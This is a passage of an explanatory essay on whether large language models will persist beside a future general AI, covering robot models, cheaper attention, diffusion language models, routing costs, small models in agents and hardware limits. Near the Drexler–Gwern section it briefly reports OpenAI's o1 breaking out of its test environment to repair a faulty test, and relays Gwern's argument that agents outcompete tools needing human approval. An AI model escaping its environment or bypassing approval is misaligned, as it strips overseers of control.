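Joining the two parts can damage the language part, a form of catastrophic forgetting, because the action expert starts untrained and its large early errors also change the backbone's weights. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg, Ichter and colleagues (2025) stopped these errors from reaching the backbone and trained it separately to predict movements as tokens. The resulting robots followed instructions better. π₀ and its successors are the better evidence for the component view, because neither the backbone nor the action expert could do the job alone.

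### Whether the language part could shrink to an interface

A general system has to understand requests and report its results, but a small language module might be enough for that, while a world model or some other network determines what to do. Balestriero and LeCun's captioning experiment divided the work this way, with a small language model putting into words what the JEPA had represented.

Human brains offer some support for this idea. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people who have lost most of their language after brain damage. Some of these people can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what causes what. Hassabis's expectation that AI systems will plan in images also supports the idea somewhat, although he wants that ability inside the same large model.

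The usual objection to making the language model a small module of a general system is that language carries most of the knowledge people have recorded. The amount of data is a poor measure of what it teaches. LeCun has argued in lectures that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs have read (2 million bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours is about 10¹⁴ bytes), but nobody could learn contract law, organic chemistry or the history of Rome from any amount of silent video. If the thinking part of a general system learned these subjects by reading, it would be doing what LLMs do now, and the small module would only put its conclusions into words.

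Models have also learned more about the physical world from text than many people expected. In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said the effectiveness of transformers for language was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in the world. He suspects that language contains more information about the world than linguists thought, and that human ratings add a little more because the raters live in the world.

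The reply is convincing for law, medicine, programming and science, but weak for physical skill. No text explains in usable detail how hard to grip a wet glass, which is why π₀ needed thousands of hours of robot data. The reply also shows only that a general system must learn from text at some point. An LLM could be used to train another network and then be discarded, much as a captioning program built on an LLM generated many of the training texts for Balestriero and LeCun's model. For now, π₀ is evidence against the interface idea, because its backbone is ten times as large as the module that moves the arm.

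### Layers that mix attention with cheaper mechanisms

LLMs may also change gradually until the name no longer fits. Attention, for example, is already changing. In an ordinary transformer, every layer stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query with all the stored keys and combines the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. A longer text therefore needs more memory and more comparisons.

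Linear attention, one of the cheaper mechanisms, adds every key and value to a single table of fixed size:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ  and  oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Computing the output oₜ takes the same amount of work however long the text is, but the stored items can interfere with each other. If keys have 128 numbers, the table can keep at most 128 unrelated items fully separate, and a long document contains far more. Newer versions therefore erase what the table holds under a similar key before writing a new item.

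Most developers who use such layers also keep some full attention. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI presents a 48-billion-parameter model in which three of every four attention layers use a mechanism of this kind. Only the remaining quarter needs memory that grows with the length of the text, which reduces this memory by up to 75%. For comparison, Moonshot trained a full-attention version on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The mixed model did slightly better on most tests and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens in its context. The mixture reduces the computation needed for long texts, but the number of comparisons in the remaining full-attention layers still grows with the square of the length.

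By contrast, another Chinese developer, MiniMax, returned to full attention in every layer with its M2 model in October 2025. Its January 2025 model had used full attention in only one layer out of eight. MiniMax said this mixture had proved weaker at multi-step reasoning once the models became large, which small tests had not revealed. Moonshot's comparison was careful, but its model had 48 billion parameters, with only 3 billion active for any token, so the comparison may not show what happens at the largest scale.

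Fixed-size memory could have a benefit besides lower cost, since it forces a layer to condense earlier input. Moonshot's benchmarks do not show whether mixed models learn better maps of a city or more consistent pictures of an office as a result.

### Language models that write by diffusion

A larger departure is to stop writing from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes. Nie, Zhu, You and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters. For each training text x, the software picks a share t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network sees the partly hidden text x̃ and predicts all the missing tokens:

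L(θ) = −average of [(1/t) × Σ log p_θ(xᵢ | x̃)], summed over the hidden tokens i

This loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. LLaDA therefore learns a probability distribution over texts, as an ordinary LLM does, though it is trained differently. To generate text, it predicts every blank at once, keeps the most probable predictions, blanks out the rest and predicts those again.

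Writing 1,000 tokens might take 100 passes instead of 1,000. But the network chooses the tokens in each pass independently of each other. If a sentence could equally well mention New York or Los Angeles, and the network fills in both words of the name in the same pass, it may write "New Angeles". Using more passes reduces such errors but also makes the gain in speed smaller.

Nie and colleagues found LLaDA roughly comparable to Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. They also gave models a line from a Chinese poem and asked for the next or preceding line. GPT-4o, an ordinary LLM, gave the next line correctly in 83% of cases but the preceding line in only 34%. LLaDA did about equally well on both tasks, so it was better than GPT-4o at giving the preceding line but much worse at giving the next one.

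Google DeepMind published a comparison of its experimental Gemini Diffusion with a small ordinary model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, in May 2025:

| Test | Gemini Diffusion | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | 30.9% | 28.5% |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Doctoral-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 40.4% | 56.5% |
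| Knowledge in many languages (Global MMLU) | 69.1% | 79.0% |

Gemini Diffusion generated about 1,479 tokens per second, many times the usual speed of ordinary models at the time. It was about as good at programming as the ordinary model it was compared with, but well behind in science and general knowledge. Both models were small and are old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how a very large diffusion model would compare now.

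The change may be smaller than it looks, because developers can convert an existing LLM. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5, an ordinary LLM, and trained it further to fill in blanks. The new model kept much of what Qwen2.5 had learned from text.

### When a changed model stops being a language model

Four features could decide whether a changed model is still an LLM: its training data, its training objective, its network design and its role in the larger system. Network design is the least useful of them. Users don't care which kind of attention a model has, and recurrent networks were predicting text long before the transformer. By the other three features, a system is still an LLM if it meets these conditions:

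- *Data.* The main network learned most of what its tasks require from text. Developers can check this by training a smaller copy without the text and measuring how much ability is lost.
- *Objective.* It learned by predicting tokens of that text, whether the next ones or hidden ones.
- *Role.* No other learned network does work that the system can't do without. Ordinary software such as a search engine or a proof-checker does not count.

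A system that meets the first two conditions but fails the third contains an LLM as a component. If a system's main network fails either of the first two, the system is something else, even if it uses a small LLM to communicate.

| System | Data | Objective | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Text | Predicts hidden tokens | Does the whole task | LLM |
| π₀ | Web text and images, then robot data | Backbone first learned to predict text, action expert learns movements | Backbone and action expert both necessary | LLM as a component |
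| Balestriero and LeCun's text model | Text | Brings embeddings of related texts together | Represents text but can't write | Not an LLM |

Kimi Linear easily meets the definition, since only its network design is unusual. AlphaEvolve counts as an LLM with tools because its evaluator is ordinary software. LLaDA meets the definition only because the second condition allows hidden tokens. A strict definition that requires next-token prediction would exclude LLaDA and imply that Qwen2.5 stopped being a language model partway through its conversion into Dream 7B.

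The test would be hardest to apply to the single model of text, images and video that Hassabis wants. Video could make up most of its training data by volume while text still supplied most of its information about law or chemistry. To measure what each contributed, researchers would have to train one version without the text and another without the video, then compare them task by task. The answer might differ between tasks, so the same network could count as a language model when drafting a contract but not when steering a robot.

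## Language models as cheap, limited tools beside a general system

Even if the strongest future system contained no language model, people might keep using language models alongside it because they cost less. Supporters of coexistence also argue that a limited tool is easier to test and direct than a system that can do almost anything. The cost argument is easier to examine because companies already choose between expensive and cheap models.

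### When trying the cheap model first saves money

Suppose a general system charges C for a task, while a cheap model charges c and succeeds with probability p. A company can try the cheap model first, spend v on checking the answer, and pay for the general system only when the answer is wrong. The average cost per task is then

c + v + (1 − p)C

This is less than C only if

c + v < pC

An insurer might want the date and the amount from each claim letter. Suppose a cheap language model costs c = $0.01 per attempt, checking its answer costs v = $0.02, and it succeeds with probability p = 0.9. Letters it fails on go to a general system, which costs C = $1 per letter. The average cost is then $0.01 + $0.02 + $0.10 = $0.13, a saving of 87 cents per letter compared with using the general system alone. If only the general system's price falls, the saving shrinks, and it disappears at C = $0.03/0.9,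 or about $0.033. Below that price, it is cheaper to send every letter straight to the general system, even though a single attempt by the language model may still cost less than a third as much.

Such a fall in price is plausible. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. But cheap models get cheaper too, and if c, v and C all fall by the same factor, the condition is unchanged while the saving shrinks by that factor. A 600-fold fall in all three would reduce the insurer's saving from 87 cents to about 0.15 cents per letter. If maintaining the second model costs $10,000 a month, the insurer would then need about 7 million letters a month to recover that cost, instead of 11,500. Very low prices therefore favor using one system for everything, except where the volume is enormous.

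Checking a language model's output can cost more than running the model. A program can confirm at almost no cost that an extracted date appears in the letter. But an employee who earns $30 an hour costs 50 cents a minute, and a one-minute check by that employee would raise the average cost per letter from $0.13 to $0.61.

The formula also assumes that the check catches every error. If it misses a share m of them and each missed error does damage D, the average cost becomes

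c + v + (1 − p)[(1 − m)C + mD]

With m = 0.1, the insurer pays $0.12 + 0.01D per letter. If the general system makes no errors, trying the cheap model first saves money only when a missed error costs less than $88. That is far more than the damage from a misfiled email, but it can be far less than the damage from a wrong dose of medicine.

C is the price of the specific task, which may be much lower than the system's average price per task. A general system that used little computation on easy letters might process them for a few cents, and would then compete directly with the cheap model.

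### Choosing the model in advance

A company can avoid paying for failed first attempts if it can predict which model a task needs. Routing means sending each task to the cheapest model expected to do it well enough. If the router sends a share φ of the tasks to an expensive model that costs ρ times as much as the cheap one, the bill becomes smaller by the factor

R = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) calculates the savings from routing requests between two models when one costs 25 times as much as the other. Sending 5% of requests to the expensive model makes the bill 11.4 times smaller than sending it all of them, and sending 2% makes the bill 16.9 times smaller. The reduction factor can never exceed the price ratio.

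Real savings are usually lower. Hard requests tend to be long, and if the 2% that go to the expensive model use 100 times as many tokens as the others, the savings factor drops from 16.9 to 1.46. The router must also recognize which requests are hard. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one 99%, and the company wants 98%. If nothing about a request reveals its difficulty, the router has to send 89% of requests to the expensive model, and the bill falls by only about a tenth. A model that is right on 99% of requests overall may still be wrong on every question about drug interactions.

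Routing has become a large business. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to about 400 models, agreed in August 2026 to sell itself to the payments company Stripe for more than $8 billion, according to *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026).

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers under equal conditions, using 13 leading models and about 12,400 questions. Several recent methods, including OpenRouter's commercial router, did no better than using the best single model, and they did not reliably lower costs without losing accuracy. Perfect routing would have done much better, because the models have different strengths. But on many questions only one model had the right answer, and the routers often failed to pick it. *SeLMRoute* (2026) presents a later router that chose better among the same models, but states that the results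 "do not establish reliable monetary savings".

Companies that sell or use routers report much larger savings. 潘's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠* relays several cases from the technology publication The Information. Palantir cut the computing cost of one task by 97% by moving it from GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Cognition, which makes a programming agent, says its router matched Claude Fable 5 on a coding benchmark at 35% lower cost. Vendors publicize their successes, but these figures may not conflict with Li and colleagues' results. A company with one easy, repetitive task can test a small model on it once and then switch, without guessing the difficulty of each request. Li and colleagues left out the tests that leading models had already mastered, so their routers had to guess the difficulty of requests for which it is hardest to predict.

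### Small models inside agents

Many of an agent's calls to a language model are repetitive and ask for something simple, such as a command in a fixed format. Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that small models should handle most of these calls. They count a model as small if it runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device to serve one user's agent, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By their figures, a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They add that a small model trained on a single output format is less likely to reply in the wrong one.

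They describe how a company could turn an agent's own records into specialized small models:

1. *Record the calls.* Software logs what the agent asks its large model and what the model answers.
2. *Clean the records.* The developers remove personal and confidential details. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough.
3. *Group the tasks.* A program sorts the calls into recurring types, such as summarizing one kind of document.
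4. *Train the specialists.* For each type, the developers choose a small model and train it further on the recorded examples.
5. *Repeat.* They collect new records and retrain as the work changes.

Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could handle 40% of the calls in Open Operator, which automates workflows, 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on what each agent does, without replacing the calls and measuring the result. If every call cost the same and the small models were 20 times cheaper, the bills would fall by 38% to 67%, but the calls left to the large model, such as planning and debugging, are probably the longest and most expensive. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends the same division of work, with large models kept for complex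 reasoning, safety-critical judgments and very long texts.

Belcak and colleagues accept one objection to small models as valid. A provider of a general model can keep its hardware busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company's own specialized model may sit idle for most of the day. A small model that costs a twentieth as much to run loses that entire advantage if its hardware is busy only 5% of the time and the large model's hardware is always busy. They consider the question open but expect better scheduling software to help small models.

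Among open models, whose weights anyone can download, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost usage share to medium and large ones in the year after November 2024. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found this in *State of AI*, an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, where some of them work. These data would not include a specialist model that a company runs on its own machines, so the decline is only weak evidence against Belcak and colleagues.

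### What customers choose

By the late summer of 2026, most of the text that passed through OpenRouter went to cheap models. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, sorted about six weeks of traffic by price:

| Price per million tokens | Share of traffic, by input price | Share of traffic, by output price |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | about 80% | 57% |
| $5 or more | 3.3% | 10.5% |

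The investor Tunguz (2026) reports in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* that six models handled 80% of the traffic among the top models in one week of August. They cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5, and scored about 77% as high as the best model on a standard index. Martindale (2026) estimates in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-priced models offer 90% of the flagships' capability for a sixth of the cost.

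Spending is distributed differently from token use. Codesota's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* covers 30 applications over 30 days. They spent $75 million, including $25 million on Claude Opus 4.6, while a cheap model from Xiaomi processed the most tokens. The cost condition predicts this pattern if customers use cheap models for bulk work and pay for a strong one when failure is likely or expensive. The pattern could also arise if some customers save money on the model and pay later for its mistakes. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) points out that the data cannot distinguish these explanations.

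The figures exaggerate the popularity of cheap models because, as Tunguz notes, they leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A low price alone doesn't attract much use. In the 2025 data, a 10% lower price went with about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as the small model Qwen2 7B and processed roughly 9,000 times as many tokens. A model that fails often has a low p, so its users pay for many checks and retries.

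The main limitation of these data for predicting the future of LLMs is that the cheap models in them are seldom limited tools. Many, such as DeepSeek's, are large, general models that are a little weaker than the best and far cheaper. The data therefore show LLMs coexisting with better LLMs. LLMs could also coexist with a general system of another design, provided that it cost many times as much as they did. New models do not always take customers from old ones. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro enlarged the market without any obvious loss to other models.

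### How long old models stay in use

Models that run on their developers' servers rarely stay available for long. Keeping an old model running takes up hardware that could run a newer one, and fewer and fewer customers use it. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 in January 2024, less than four years after releasing it, and *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (Cawley, 2026) describes even faster turnover now. During the six weeks Selland examined, four models dropped out of OpenRouter's top 50. They had processed 1.07 trillion tokens a week, and their successors entered the list processing 1.09 trillion, so the customers had apparently just moved to the next version.

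About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a much larger share than among those who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models were the first to solve some problem for their early users, who then built software around them and had little reason to rebuild it. These users can stay with a model only while its provider keeps it running.

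Open models can last much longer, because their developers can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded. In August 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open, according to Mills. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best example of a long-lived model. It learned by predicting hidden words in text, and its basic version has only 110 million parameters. BERT cannot hold a conversation, but developers use it to classify texts and turn them into embeddings. In 2025 it was still among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, although the counts include automated downloads.

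Li and colleagues give a reason for this survival. Several of the routers they tested use an embedding model to represent each question, and these routers did about as well when a BERT model from 2019 replaced a model with 7 billion parameters. So software that chooses among the newest LLMs can depend on one of the oldest language models still in use. GPT-3 is a closer precedent than BERT for the chatbots most people know, because customers can reach those chatbots only through a provider.

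### Which niches need a language model

People who expect LLMs to survive as tools usually mention the same few uses. Some of them don't require a language model at all.

| Niche | What the tool does | Whether it must be a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, such as sorting email | Chooses from a fixed list of labels | No, a small network trained on labeled examples can be enough |
| Extraction, such as amounts from invoices | Finds and copies certain facts | Only if the documents vary a lot in form and wording |
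| Translation | Writes the same content in another language | Yes, or something trained in much the same way |
| Search in private documents | Finds passages and often writes an answer | Yes for writing the answer, but finding passages takes only embeddings |
| Offline use, such as a talking appliance | Works without a connection | Only if it has to understand or produce free speech or text |

For classification and much extraction work, a general system could build the tool. It would label examples, train a small network on them, test the network and give it the routine cases. At the insurer's prices, labeling 50,000 examples would cost $50,000, which a tool that saved 87 cents per letter would recover after about 57,000 letters. If the insurer had already sent 50,000 letters to the general system, the labeled examples would be in its records, as in the procedure of Belcak and colleagues.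 For letters with a fixed layout, the general system could write an ordinary program without a neural network.

Translation is harder to hand over completely to small models. A tourist who wants to read a menu needs only a cheap tool, and Aubakirova and colleagues place translation among the low-cost, low-volume uses for which a good enough model is easy to find. But Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a translator can benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. The most demanding translations might therefore go to the general system, and the rest to a small model.

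The last two niches in the table don't depend on a low price. Hackaday's *What Will An LLM Be Good For In The Plateau Of Productivity?* predicts that companies will use local models to search documents too sensitive to send to an outside provider, and that people will talk to household appliances. A general system on an outside provider's servers could not take over this work even if it were free. One that ran on the company's own machines could do the document search, so LLMs will keep that niche only while general systems need too much memory or too many chips to run there.

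Cheap tools will probably exist beside a general system, but it is less clear that they would be LLMs. If an insurer trained a small Qwen model further on claim letters, the result would still be an LLM in the sense used here, because it learned most of what it needs by predicting tokens of text. A network trained from scratch to output only "spam" or "not spam" would not be an LLM. A small network that learned to write by imitating text from a general system would count as one, since it too predicts tokens of text, even if the general system used a different design and no present-day model had any part in the small network's training.

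Belcak and colleagues wouldn't call any of these tools LLMs, because they reserve "large" for models that don't fit on a consumer device. Under either definition, the method of learning from text by prediction is more likely to survive, in small tools, than the models and providers of 2026 are.

### Why a limited tool is easier to test

The second argument for coexistence would apply even if the general system cost nothing. Drexler argues that stable products made for a specific purpose are well suited to extensive testing before release. A simple calculation shows why. If testers draw n cases at random from a tool's real work and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a tool with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing:

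(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. That bound holds only while the tool and its work stay the same. A program with fixed weights that reads one kind of claim letter can meet both conditions. A general system that keeps learning may behave differently a month after the test, and nobody can draw a random sample from everything people might ask it to do. Regulators have a much easier task when they approve emergency brakes for cars, because the brakes do one job and don't change on the road.

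This argument supports narrow tools, and a small LLM isn't necessarily narrow. If it can read and write any text, a user or a malicious document can lead it into situations that nobody tested, whereas a spam filter can at worst choose the wrong label. A company could also get some of the same safety from a general system by freezing its weights and accepting only one of two labels as output. It would pay more per message but would not need a separate tool.

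To address the problem of direction, Drexler proposes separating the development of AI systems from their use. The system that develops a translation program needs broad abilities and a lot of computing power, but the finished program doesn't need the ability to develop software or any goal besides translating. People can inspect and approve each product before they use it.

### Drexler's services and Gwern's objection

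Drexler uses this separation to describe general intelligence differently, as a collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and programming, that includes the service of developing new services. When someone requests something that no existing product can do, one service interprets the request and asks for clarification, another suggests designs, and others build the product, test it and monitor it in use. Together the services can learn to do any task, although each product stays fixed until its next version. The collection can include agents, as products with limited tasks. Drexler argues that a single agent that constantly rewrites itself would add nothing of value, because the collection can already do whatever people would want from such an agent.

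If Drexler is right, the general system would consist of limited tools, so they would not have to survive beside it. LLMs could be among these tools as long as they did some job better or more cheaply than the alternatives.

The best-known objection predates Drexler's report. Holden Karnofsky had suggested building advanced AI as a tool like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but lets a person decide whether to take it. An agent would calculate the route and then drive it. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will beat such tools both economically and in intelligence.

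The economic argument is that people slow the process down. If human decisions take up a share h of the total time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by the factor

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

With h = 0.5, AI can make the process at most twice as fast, however good it gets. Human involvement may also stop improving the result. Teams of a human and a chess program once beat programs playing alone, but according to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided such games.

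Gwern argues that a system that can act can also learn better, because it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. He adds that an agent can limit itself to giving answers, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool at anything a tool can do. But this argument leaves out price. A general agent can check spelling as well as a spelling checker, but few people would use it for that if it cost a hundred times as much.

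Gwern's objection is also more about whether a system waits for human approval than about how many kinds of task it can do. A program that deletes spam without asking is a narrow agent, and a chatbot that only answers questions is a broad tool. Even if agents replaced every system that waits for approval, cheap, narrow agents could still work beside a general one.

Since 2025, agents have spread about as Gwern expected. On OpenRouter, reasoning models, which suit multi-step work, went from almost none of the traffic in early 2025 to more than half by November. The share of tokens from requests in which the model called a tool also rose that year. Programming grew from 11% of tokens to more than 50%, and programming requests were long, often including whole sections of code. Many customers apparently wanted a model that would fix the program, not just give advice as earlier ones had. *Aren't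 AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, agrees that developers build agents because users want them, and adds that training for effectiveness makes models more agent-like anyway. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. If this tendency is general, developers can't keep a powerful model a mere tool just by deciding to.

The record is less favorable to Drexler, but it does not refute him. Developers still train a model in one process and release it as a fixed product, and most agents work on limited tasks that users give them. But he did not emphasize how many services a single model could provide. The same LLM now translates, programs and answers questions, and a company that wants a new service can often get it by writing new instructions for an existing model. It has a reason to build a specialized model only once the task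 is frequent enough for the savings to cover the cost.

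## Hardware requirements

A company has reason to keep a specialized language model only while it costs less than the alternative, so the future of such models depends partly on how much computing a general system would need. If a general system needs a data center, LLMs could keep the work that people want done offline, instantly or for almost nothing, but they would lose most of that advantage if it could run on a gaming PC, as Steven Byrnes expects. Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run models efficiently, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that chips are too close to their physical limits for a general system to arrive, in which case it could not displace LLMs.

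### Memory and speed

The weights of a model with N parameters take up N × b bytes of memory, where b is the number of bytes per parameter. Developers often train with 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter and then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to run the model. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB at 16 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits.

To write one token, a chip has to fetch every weight it uses from memory. When a model serves a single person, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth (the number of bytes the memory delivers per second) sets a ceiling on speed:

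tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / bytes read per token

A laptop whose memory delivers 100 GB per second can therefore run the 4 GB model at no more than 25 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, but a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before answering would take more than 13 minutes to begin its answer. Long texts slow generation further because the chip must also read the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, these take up about 131 KB per token, so a context of 32,000 tokens adds about 4.2 GB. This roughly doubles the memory needed and halves the speed.

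Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. At one byte each, all the parameters would fit on nine graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB of memory each. Yet *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* quotes DeepSeek's technical report as giving 320 GPUs as the smallest unit for generating text.

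The extra GPUs let many users share each fetch of the model's weights. Byrnes's post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) quotes figures from Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, for GPUs of about 2022. They could perform up to 10¹⁵ operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second, which is 1,000 operations per byte fetched. A one-byte weight needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so about 500 tokens must share each fetch to keep the GPU busy. A provider with thousands of simultaneous users can arrange this. A laptop with one user can't, so a model running on it makes poor use of the chip and seems cheap mainly because the owner has already paid for the laptop.

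### What phones and laptops run

With macOS 27, Apple put a language model on every Mac that supports its AI features, and any program can call it. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) describes the larger of Apple's two on-device models, which has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. Siri's new voices and dictation run on it. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model would take 10 GB, a large share of an ordinary laptop's working memory. Apple keeps it in flash storage, which holds a computer's files and is cheaper and slower than working memory, and the software activates a few parts for each prompt.

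A rough calculation shows why the software chooses parts of the model once per prompt rather than once per token. Four billion parameters at 4 bits take up 2 GB. If the flash storage delivers 5 GB per second, loading them takes 0.4 seconds. A user will hardly notice that delay once per prompt, but repeating it for every token would limit the model to 2.5 tokens per second. Reading the same parameters from working memory at 100 GB per second allows up to 50 tokens per second.

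Phones have less memory, so compression matters more. *Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple was in early talks in July with PrismML, a startup that has shrunk a 27-billion-parameter model to under 4 GB. That is less than 1.2 bits per parameter, and the compressed model uses no more memory than the 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

Local models already work alongside larger ones. *Apple's third-generation Foundation Models explained* (Mendes, 2026) covers both the on-device and cloud models that Apple announced in June. *AnyLanguageModel 1.0* (Mattt, 2026) presents software that lets an app use the same commands for Apple's model, an open model on the device or a model on a provider's servers. These shared commands make it easier to add a local LLM to an app, but they would make it just as easy to replace the LLM with something else.

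### If a general system needs more computing

The strongest reasoning systems have needed far more computing than a laptop can supply, at least when they were new. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, tried OpenAI's o3 on the first of them. The model scored 75.7% using about 330,000 tokens per puzzle, and 87.5% using 172 times as much computing, or about 57 million tokens per puzzle. Even if a laptop could run o3 at 25 tokens per second, it would need about 26 days to generate 57 million tokens for one puzzle.

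The cost of running AI systems can fall quickly. ARC Prize estimated that the longer o3 runs cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, it found that GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly better for less than $12 per puzzle. If a general system were expensive at first and then became cheaper at a similar rate, LLMs would soon lose the work they had kept only because of price. They would keep offline work for longer, because a system that costs little to use in a data center may still be far too large for a phone.

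According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's Greg Brockman says the industry is "three orders of magnitude off" the computing power it needs, and that AI that is always working for everyone would require about 10 billion GPUs. That is about 1.2 GPUs per person. Although a data-center GPU is more powerful than a gaming one, this figure is much closer to Byrnes's estimate than to a data center for each system.

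Memory has been scarce in 2026 because AI data centers have bought so much of it. The fast memory used beside AI chips competes with ordinary memory for factory capacity, and Micron, one of the largest manufacturers, estimates that it needs about three times as much silicon per gigabyte. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would leave the consumer memory business to supply larger customers. If a general system needed more memory than an LLM, a continuing shortage would help keep it expensive. But the shortage also makes it harder to put LLMs on phones, where a 4 GB model takes up a third of 12 GB of memory. The shortage reflects demand for current AI and doesn't show what a different design would need.

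Dettmers thinks computing will run short for a more basic reason. He argues that GPUs stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from changes engineers can make only once, such as storing numbers in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects only trade-offs from now on, such as saving memory but calculating less efficiently. PrismML's compression may be such a trade-off, though one that could suit a phone. He also argues that each further improvement of the same size in AI takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. In December 2025 he concluded that only one or two years of scaling were left. Models kept improving through the first of those years, for example in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, so the slowdown has not yet appeared in results.

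Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI, replied that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. According to the summary of his figures in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software could therefore make training up to five times as efficient on the same chips. We would expect the low figure for inference, given the bandwidth limit.

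Dettmers's claim that the transformer is "close to physically optimal" is a judgment, unlike Fu's percentages and the speeds of past GPUs, which are measurements. His conclusion depends on this claim, because a much more efficient design could reach general ability without better chips. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so such efficiency is physically possible, though the brain's hardware is different from a GPU's.

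### Byrnes's estimate of one gaming GPU

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that researchers have known how to build such a system for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient.

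His calculation has three steps:

1. *Count the signals.* The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second.
2. *Convert them into arithmetic.* Byrnes allows one operation per signal, or at most 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. *Compare the GPU.* An RTX 4090 performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, almost the same number.

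Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ as a very cautious upper bound. He thinks a program that used the brain's method of learning directly might need about 100 times less computing than one that simulated nerve cells, though he doesn't justify this figure. He illustrates the difference with software that imitates an old Nintendo game console. An almost perfect imitation struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC, while rougher versions had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs.

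Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of information, which an RTX 4090 could read 100 times per second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. That would not fit in the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory, but Byrnes kept his odds. He argues that most memories are inactive at any moment and that researchers would find ways around a memory limit.

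The calculation builds on a longer study, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith allowed up to 10¹⁵ signals per second and between 1 and 100 operations for each, so his plausible range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He also used other methods, such as scaling up from artificial networks that do the work of a known part of the brain like the visual cortex, but gave those estimates less weight.

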